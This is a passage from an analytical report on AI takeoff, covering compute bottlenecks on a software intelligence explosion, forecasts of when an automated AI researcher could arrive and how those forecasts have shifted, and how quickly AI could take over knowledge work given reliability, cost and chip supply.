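where *L* is research labour, *C* is experiment compute, and ρ sets how well one replaces the other. If ρ is zero or above, more labour always helps, without limit. (At zero, the equation reduces to the form that Davidson and Houlden use.) If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and with compute fixed at its present level even unlimited labour can raise research effort only by a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). The effect of a 900-fold increase in labour varies accordingly:

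| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 times | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where ρ is −0.2, in which unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would easily allow the speeds Davidson and Houlden consider likely. But according to Tadepalli, models of AI and economic growth usually assume a tighter bottleneck, with an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how labour and capital replace each other across the economy. If AI research is like the rest of the economy, progress on fixed hardware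 could speed up for a while without an explosion.

Past experience gives some reason to think AI research is different. The compute available to AI researchers has grown much faster than their numbers. If compute and researchers were strong complements, the shortage of people should by now have made additional chips nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. However, this argument works only if any experiment is as good as any other. Davidson and Houlden note that the most informative experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. That amount has risen as models have grown, so companies may not be able to run many more of these experiments than before.

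*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can substitute for compute. Labour and compute came out as substitutes when the paper measured total research compute, but the same data made them complements when it accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

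Evidence from past discoveries supports the sceptics. Henry Josephson wrote for Epoch AI that he and his colleagues had reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If future advances are similar, a company could not find them with small experiments and then scale them up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful reading of such evidence, in which developers had little reason to look for methods that work well without more compute because they expected to have more every year. If hardware were fixed, they would look harder, although nobody knows what they would find.

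AI researchers seem less worried about a shortage of compute. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that having only a tenth of their compute would slow them by about 40%. That would give compute a weight of only about 0.2 in research, instead of the half in the equation above. But they were guessing about a tenfold cut, and 900 times the labour on the same chips would leave each researcher with about a thousandth of today's compute.

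No company has ever had anything like that ratio of researchers to chips, so past data cannot determine the value of ρ. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which AI companies give randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though adding AI workers instead of people could make it cheaper.

### Research taste

A researcher with better taste gets more out of each experiment. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better choices raise this to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. In this example, better choices can raise the success rate at most tenfold, but a researcher with exceptional taste may also think of experiments that lead to much larger improvements.

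*AI 2027* claimed that this effect would be very large. Davidson and Houlden report that its analysis had software progressing 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder and 417 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher. The two differ mainly in taste, so most of the 83-fold gap depends on an ability that nobody knows how to measure well. The 417-fold figure also far exceeds the cap in the table, unless ρ is very close to zero or taste makes compute itself more productive, which the simple equation leaves out.

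Evidence on AI's research taste is encouraging but limited. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Other researchers had AI attempt whole research projects and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Picking the better of two ideas is also easier than having a good one, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests in its November study useful.

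Developing research taste may itself require compute. Researchers develop it by seeing which ideas work, and results from the largest runs are scarce and expensive. An AI that had read every internal experiment report at a company would start with more experience than any person, but it might still have to wait for new large-scale results to improve its judgment further.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. If it optimises routine code but not the parts of training that need new ideas, those parts soon account for most of the cost and progress slows again. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. At first, a forecaster watching a capabilities index could not easily tell it from an intelligence explosion.

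### Training runs and data

Training a new model can take months, whereas the software doublings in Davidson and Houlden's simulation take days. A developer could upgrade an existing model between major runs, or accept a smaller gain in ability for a shorter run. Davidson and Houlden simulated the second option by requiring the length of a training run to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, with the extra doubling used to shorten the run. This changed the chance of three years' progress in one year by only about a percentage point. Training time therefore makes an explosion lasting days implausible, but is a weak objection to one lasting a year.

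Data could be a more serious limit. If most algorithmic progress has come from better data, as the researcher Beren Millidge argues, faster coding and cleverer training methods may achieve less than the historical trend suggests. Developers can filter their existing text better, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that to be a one-off gain. AI can write new exercises without help when a program can mark the answers, as in coding and mathematics. This is harder for negotiating, managing people or treating patients, where the evidence comes from events outside the company.

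An explosion might therefore be narrow. AI could improve very quickly at making algorithms more efficient and much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but add that a narrow system might discover a much better way to learn from little data, which would soon make progress broad.

### Feedback loops that add hardware

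Software is one of three loops through which AI could improve itself. In the second, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the third, the industrial loop, AI and robots expand the economy's capacity to build chip factories, power stations and more robots.

The software loop is the fastest because a developer can copy a better algorithm onto chips it already owns. A better chip design is of no use until the chips are made and installed, which usually takes years. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year as chips improved, halving roughly every two years. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, but their units also count gains in ability, so the comparison is rough. The industrial loop would probably be the slowest to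 start, since it has to move earth, steel and electricity as well as information, but it could go the furthest because only it greatly increases the number of chips.

The world's stock of AI computing power currently doubles about every seven months, but most of that growth comes from investors moving money into AI from the rest of the economy. AI companies' own revenue covers only part of their spending. Growth cannot continue at this pace once AI takes up a large share of economic output. A self-sustaining industrial loop would have to pay for its growth out of the extra output that AI creates. Local opposition can also slow construction. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after protests from residents.

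The loops reinforce one another, so an intelligence explosion could happen even if the software-only argument fails. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, progress keeps accelerating if the combined strength of the loops exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade on fixed hardware, but progress would keep accelerating if investment in chips and data added another 0.3. The acceleration would then depend partly on how fast people and machines can build things, and would probably unfold over years instead of months.

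## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

AI Futures Project explains its assumptions, calculations and changes of mind in unusual detail, so its forecasts are a good example of how people turn uncertain arguments into dates. Its dates are also among the earliest. In November 2026 everyone in the group expected an SAR in 2027, but three months earlier most of them had expected it to take years longer.

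### From a trend to a date

A simple forecast needs a trend, a guess about how it will continue, and a point on it that would count as the milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) starts from METR's time horizons and a guess at the horizon an AC would need. These guesses differ widely. Kokotajlo first guessed an 80% horizon of three years of human work, and later lowered this to one year. A reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project blog that Lifland's figure was 125 years.

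Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026. The table projects this forward, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a rate invented for the example.

| Horizon an AC needs | Doublings needed | Date at 5.5 months each | Date at 4 months each | Date if doublings keep getting shorter |
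|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.0 | May 2030 | April 2029 | April 2028 |
| 3 years | 10.6 | February 2031 | October 2029 | July 2028 |
| 125 years | 15.9 | August 2033 | August 2031 | December 2028 |

If every doubling takes four months, raising the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the AC by more than two years. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the delay is only eight months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months (4 / 0.1).

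The group prefers a curve that speeds up in this way because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. The horizon would then have to become infinite at some point, which never happens on a steady exponential. When Kokotajlo tried a steady exponential in December 2025 and kept his other settings, his forecast for the AC moved from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, it moved only to 2030.

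A physicist objected on the group's blog that an AI can be superhuman without an infinite horizon. Nobody can work for 200 years, so an AI that reliably finished 200-year projects would surpass any person. Chess programs overtook grandmasters without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. The group accepted that it was also reasonable to assume steady exponential growth with a lower requirement.

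The full model tracks effective compute instead of extrapolating the trend over calendar time, so horizons grow more slowly if companies run short of chips, money or staff, and faster as AI takes over more of the research. Once the model reaches an AC, research taste becomes the main obstacle. The wait for an SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how fast it improves. The group estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. With Lifland's middle settings, improvements in taste alone would not sustain an intelligence explosion, because each doubling of research uplift would take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster.

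Nobody knows the right value for any of these settings, so the group gives each one a range. Each run of the model draws a value from every range and produces one possible future. The dates from many runs form a probability distribution, which the forecasters adjust by hand. In December, Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the AC. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of none before 2085.

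### Later, then earlier

*AI 2027* was set in 2027 because its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the group kept the original dates, partly because changing them would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The scenario itself allowed for events in 2027 to go up to about five times slower or faster.

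The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In the comparison that gave five years, about two came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The old model assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output, it would permanently double the rate of software improvement, which ignores that improvements get harder to find. It also had a bug in how it calculated AI's contribution between 2025 and full automation. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, including experiment compute added another, and revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, added the last. Very little of the change came from new evidence about AI, as horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years.

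The April 2026 revision instead moved the forecasts earlier, and it relied more on evidence. AI Futures Project had new data from METR, including a result for Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that horizons were doubling faster than it had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an AC would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

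In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, which it trusted more than time horizons. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the excess over 1. Kokotajlo thought AI was making coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That would take 21 months and put an AC in about May 2028, almost the same date as before.

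The table shows how the median forecasts have changed. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's record, and those for April come from its statement that forecasts for TED-AI had moved about a year and a half earlier. The last two rows are for the SAR, an earlier milestone, which explains part of the drop after April.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
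|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

### Six routes to an SAR

The November revision was mostly a response to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the real world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their own model had not seen this coming. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. They then estimated the arrival of an SAR in six ways:

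| Method | How it works | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate of AI-attributable acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | Assumes AI's taste keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Projects how much more uplift each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
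| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does at each level of autonomy | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that a software-only intelligence explosion happens, and gets superintelligence in about a year | During 2027 |
| Reported uplift | Extends the growth in how productive Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. For uplift per index point, the date is July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, and December if staff reported their uplift accurately.

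The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because the simulations that pass its filter tend to start with better research taste. In the middle case, AI already matched the median human researcher in September 2026. The simulations also let automation speed up progress further, an effect most of the other methods leave out. When the group kept only simulations that also had an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR arrived later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in them.

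Filtering is a questionable way to handle a surprise. When an event that had a 4% chance under a model happens, it may be a fluke, but the measurement or the model may also be wrong. Filtering assumes that METR's measurement is right and that the model is sound for some unusual combination of settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, it would keep fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulations. If the true acceleration is only 1.2, which METR's range allows, most of the discarded simulations were more accurate than the ones kept. The group also looked for flaws in the model but reached no firm conclusions. February 2027 is therefore better read as the early end of the range than as the best estimate.

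The six results are also not fully independent, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. A mistake about Anthropic would therefore shift several dates at once. The latest date comes from staff reports, which are the data most likely to exaggerate how much AI helps. It is late because the method assumes steady exponential growth and leaves out any further acceleration as AI improves.

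### The case against 2027

Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings, then argued against the conclusion many people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. People with late forecasts often accept that AI will automate AI research, but expect a long wait before it masters fields where data is harder to collect. The METR report gives them no reason to change that expectation.

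Tadepalli also suspects that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, if experiment compute has been growing at twice its usual rate, that would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's measured speedup of 1.9 by 1.24 would leave a speedup of about 1.5 from all other causes. Anthropic would have had good reason to buy the extra compute, since more productive researchers can make better use of it.

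The reported productivity gains look less plausible when expressed as what a company would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times as fast to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that a company with that speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress being 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

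The survey understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. But OpenAI's other data also suggests a modest effect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Google DeepMind has also caught up in public models, which is hard to explain if having the best internal AI keeps a company pulling ahead. Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, and one company is enough to build an SAR. Still, a forecast for 2027 that depends on acceleration at Anthropic deserves less confidence when OpenAI, its closest rival, sees so little.

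Naam found that OpenAI's agents are reliable only on very short real tasks, which is another reason for doubt. An SAR could check and repeat its work, so it would not need to get every task right on the first attempt. But it would have to notice its own failures, and frequent failures on short tasks suggest that AI is not yet good at this.

Some people who take short timelines seriously also think the group's forecasts are too early. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi would still be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, and he thinks it is clearly a mistake to treat the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as negligible.

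### Other forecasts

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, once argued that AI progress would speed up gradually. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) now expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything. Such agents would be superintelligent, but he gives a date only for the acceleration.

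The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his forecast on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later it was solving famous open problems. Patel expects similar progress in AI research because both fields reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. The comparison is limited because a computer can check a proof cheaply, whereas testing a new way of training large models may need an expensive experiment. Noahpinion also cites work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

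Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is much less certain of an early date than his colleagues. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less training data, or might need a kind of memory that current systems lack. A worldwide shortage of compute around 2028 could also slow progress. He considers recursive self-improvement one of the largest gaps in his knowledge.

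These forecasts concern different milestones, so the dates in the next table do not measure disagreement directly:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI, able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Could arrive by 2028 |
| Sam Altman, 2026 | Superintelligence that does better work than many chief executives and the best scientists | By 2028 |
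| Zvi, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, prediction platforms, combined, December 2025 | AGI, with definitions that vary between questions | 50% by 2030 |
| AI academics, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |

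Legg and Alexander may disagree less than they seem to, because an AI that matches a typical person at ordinary mental tasks could still be unable to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Altman and Alexander disagree more clearly, since Altman expects the harder milestone sooner. The two oldest forecasts in the table are now the least useful, because the academics answered before AI agents could do much work and the platforms' figure came before nearly all the evidence from 2026.

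### How past forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a panel in which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) answer the same questions. Todd was on the panel and scored his own answers too.

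| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Leading 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
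| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were too cautious by the widest margin, AI experts were too cautious by a smaller one, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, it usually took 6 to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

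This record is good evidence against assuming that early dates are hype, but the errors were not independent. In early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's estimates often fell between the two outcomes. The faster progress did last, so forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue were all too low. The record is therefore closer to one large surprise than to six. Questions that resolve within 18 months also tend to concern test scores and sales, where AI has done best. A forecaster can be right about those and still be wrong about the gap between an SAR and a TED-AI.

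Predictions that attract the most attention have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five such predictions by August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about AI replacing radiologists, Elon Musk's about AI smarter than any human, Altman's about agents joining the workforce, and Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code. Five hand-picked predictions cannot establish how reliable such people are. Amodei's prediction was too early, but by September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of the code at his own company.

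Older forecasts have a mixed record. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both predicted the late 2020s by comparing the power of computers with that of the brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used a more careful version of the same method and got a median of about 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this was roughly twenty years too late, even though most of her report's assumptions held up. A 2023 update that allowed for AI speeding up research still gave 2043. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than that update assumed.

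*AI 2027* has been more accurate on some measures than others. The *AI 2027* team estimated in early 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by the team's own estimate AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what it had predicted. The team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken its forecast. According to Todd, *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

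A few months after the uplift estimate of 17%, the same group took METR's report to mean that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the story. AI improved in that time, but not enough to explain the reversal. Most of the reversal probably comes from the difficulty of estimating uplift, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that relies on uplift estimates.

### Whether the group is following noise

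One reader of AI Futures Project's blog wrote that the group had lost some trust by moving the crucial year from 2027 to 2031. The reader was comparing the most likely year in the group's story with a later median, which are different measures. But the dates have since moved back, which supports a stronger complaint. If careful forecasters can move their dates several years later and then several years earlier in about 18 months, each new date may mostly reflect whatever they read last.

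Probability theory offers a rough test of whether a forecaster is overreacting. Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR by the end of 2027 a 40% chance, then 10%, then 55% (the numbers are invented). If each probability is well judged, the squares of all the changes, including the final move to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The first two changes alone give 0.3² + 0.45², or 0.29. A forecaster can exceed the average by chance, but someone who did so repeatedly would be overreacting.

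The group's best reply is that it can explain each change. It moved its dates later when it corrected errors in its model, and earlier when AI improved faster than it had expected. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed the evidence that would shorten his timelines, including benchmark trends continuing at the same pace and AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026. The leading companies were earning about $20 billion a year when he wrote, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion a year, which met the revenue test.

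Medians also exaggerate changes of mind when much of the probability lies far in the future. In the invented forecast near the start, the median was early 2030. Adding ten percentage points to every cumulative probability moves it to spring 2029, and subtracting ten moves it to mid-2031. A forecaster can therefore move a median by two years without becoming much more or less confident. Kokotajlo's medians for AGI or a similar milestone have been fairly stable, with all those recorded from November 2020 to January 2026 falling between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland's have moved much further since 2021, when his median was 2060.

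I would be wrong to call this pure noise, but the group did make two avoidable mistakes in December.

At the time, Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would run a year or two behind *AI 2027*, but he mostly deferred to the new model, which gave later dates, and then added another year for caution. He also wrote that he expected his next revision to shorten his timelines, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of a revision should make it immediately. The swing back in 2026 partly corrected that excess caution, and the November dates could likewise prove to be an overcorrection.

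### What could settle the disagreement in 2027

Five of the group's six methods put an SAR before 2028, so a year without one would be strong evidence against the November forecast. Outsiders might not learn of an SAR at once, because a company could keep it secret. Kokotajlo would most like to see a good study of coding uplift every six months, but developers' reluctance to work without AI has made such studies hard to run. He has also said that a slowdown on benchmarks, or AI revenue only doubling in a year, would be evidence for longer timelines. In December 2025 he worried that METR might have almost stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, which would make it hard to tell steady growth from a sudden surge.

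The sceptics have been less explicit about what would change their minds, but their arguments imply some tests. Tadepalli's case would be much weaker if Anthropic showed that its experiment compute had grown no faster than usual, or if OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to report accelerations as large as Anthropic's. Evidence that better AI researchers quickly produce AI that is also better at law, management or medicine would answer the objection about the gap between an SAR and a TED-AI. The test for Naam's case is the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. If it rises from minutes to days during 2027, his main argument against the early dates will no longer hold. If it is still under an hour while benchmark horizons grow to months, forecasters will have to explain why they expect an AI that fails at many small jobs to take over all of AI research soon.

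## How fast AI could take over knowledge work

Knowledge workers, such as accountants, lawyers and programmers, work mainly with information. Few of them work at AI companies, so after a developer builds an AI that could do their jobs, it still has to reach their employers and prove useful there. A more capable AI would overcome some obstacles to adoption by itself, but others depend on people, laws and the supply of chips.

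### From a capable model to changed output

Six things stand between a capable model and a change in what a company produces:

| Link in the chain | What a more capable AI does for it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Makes fewer mistakes and catches more of its own |
| Cost per task | Needs fewer attempts and less checking, though the best models are often expensive to run |
| Computing power | Gets more work out of each chip through better software, but cannot quickly add chips or power stations |
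| Access to company systems | Writes the connecting software, but a person still has to grant permission |
| Legal responsibility | Very little until laws, contracts or insurers change |
| Reorganisation | Plans the new arrangement, but managers and staff have to accept it |

Reliability usually affects the cost of a task more than the price of the AI does. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs the employer $60. An AI attempts it for $5, a person spends 15 minutes ($15) checking the result, and the person does the whole task if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds half the time, the average cost is $5 + $15 + $30, or $50, only $10 less than without the AI. At 90% success, it is $26. Making the AI thirteen times cheaper takes less than $5 off either figure. If the AI fails only 1% of the time and the employer checks one task in ten, the cost falls below $7, but about nine bad results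 in every thousand tasks go unnoticed.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a thirteenfold price cut is realistic. The newest models, however, cost more than the old ones did. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, at a cost of $1 to $10. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 charges $40 per million tokens of output, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so the same number of tokens would cost $4 to $40. That is less than the $50 to $100 an employer might pay a software engineer for the hour. Prices will probably stay well above the cost of running the chips, because developers have to recover the cost of training and experiments from customers, as Inference Magazine's *How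 much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out.

For many tasks, checking the work is therefore the larger cost, and current models are not consistent enough for employers to stop checking. In November 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Naam estimates that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, agents reach 80% success only on jobs of about 16 minutes.

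Of the constraints on how fast AI could take over knowledge work, legal responsibility depends least on capability. When a lawyer signs a contract review, the client can sue the lawyer and the regulator can disqualify them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on AI-enabled legal advice, and such a ban applies however good the model is. Better models could help indirectly. If an AI rarely makes costly mistakes, its developer may agree to pay for them, or an insurer may cover them cheaply.

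### An AI that starts work like a remote employee

One reason change could be fast is that companies already know how to take on remote staff. They create an account, share some documents, assign a manager and check the first few weeks of work. An AI that could use ordinary office software, ask colleagues questions and learn on the job would need little more than that. An AI that was good only at handling insurance claims could take over that job without being a TED-AI.

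The AI would then spread much faster than a human skill. Once an AI has learned to handle insurance claims, a company can run a thousand copies the same afternoon if it can get the chips, whereas it has to train each human claims handler individually. Epoch AI adds that copies could share what they learn on the job and so pick up missing skills very quickly. Companies that hesitated to adopt the AI would have to compete with those that didn't, including new companies with no old procedures to protect.

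A capable AI could also help organizations adopt it. It could connect itself to an old database, work alongside the staff for a month so that managers could compare results, and write the new procedures. People do much of this work now. For example, OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit its models into their work, according to a guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. An AI that could do the engineers' job could do it for thousands of customers at once.

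OpenAI's own staff quickly adopted Codex, the company's agent. Until August 2025 the average employee spent less than 10% of their tokens on it. About a year later it was the main AI tool in every department, including Legal and Recruiting, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. But few employers build the tool themselves or have a workforce so keen to use it, and employees can rely on an agent without being replaced by it.

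Evidence on how fast AI could take over knowledge work is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. Among sessions that produced code, software professionals met a strict test of success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, so a lack of technical training was only a small handicap. Understanding the subject of the task mattered more. Novices in it succeeded 15% of the time, against 28–33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, while the AI made about 80% of those on how to do it.

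As long as that division of labour lasts, a company can use only as many agents as its knowledgeable staff can direct. The remote-worker argument depends on AI taking over the planning too. Even then, a firm of 500 people could not usefully absorb 5,000 excellent new colleagues at once, because someone would have to divide up the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that this kind of limit could hold back even millions of automated researchers. AI managers might solve the problem, but the firm's owners would have to trust them with much more than single tasks.

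### How many AI workers the chips could run

Epoch AI's rough middle estimate of OpenAI's output in autumn 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, was 19 trillion tokens a day. This combined estimates from computing power and from user traffic. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 1 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so these chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic of roughly 4 billion messages a day implied about 20 trillion tokens.

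It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. One approach starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, and another from the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks:

| | Speed of thought | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens produced per day | 19 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Tokens equal to an eight-hour human day | 240,000 | 800,000 to 8 million |
| Equivalent workers | About 80 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

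Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This counts only work that GPT-5 could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Milkweed's *Compute as People* also used METR's tasks and concluded that even if AI could do every white-collar job, there were only enough chips at the time to replace about 1% of the world's knowledge workers.

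According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year because there are more chips and the newer ones suit this work better. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate and its models needed no more computing per task, the 7 million would have become about 32 million by autumn 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models. The upper estimate for frontier models exceeds the number of workers in the United States.

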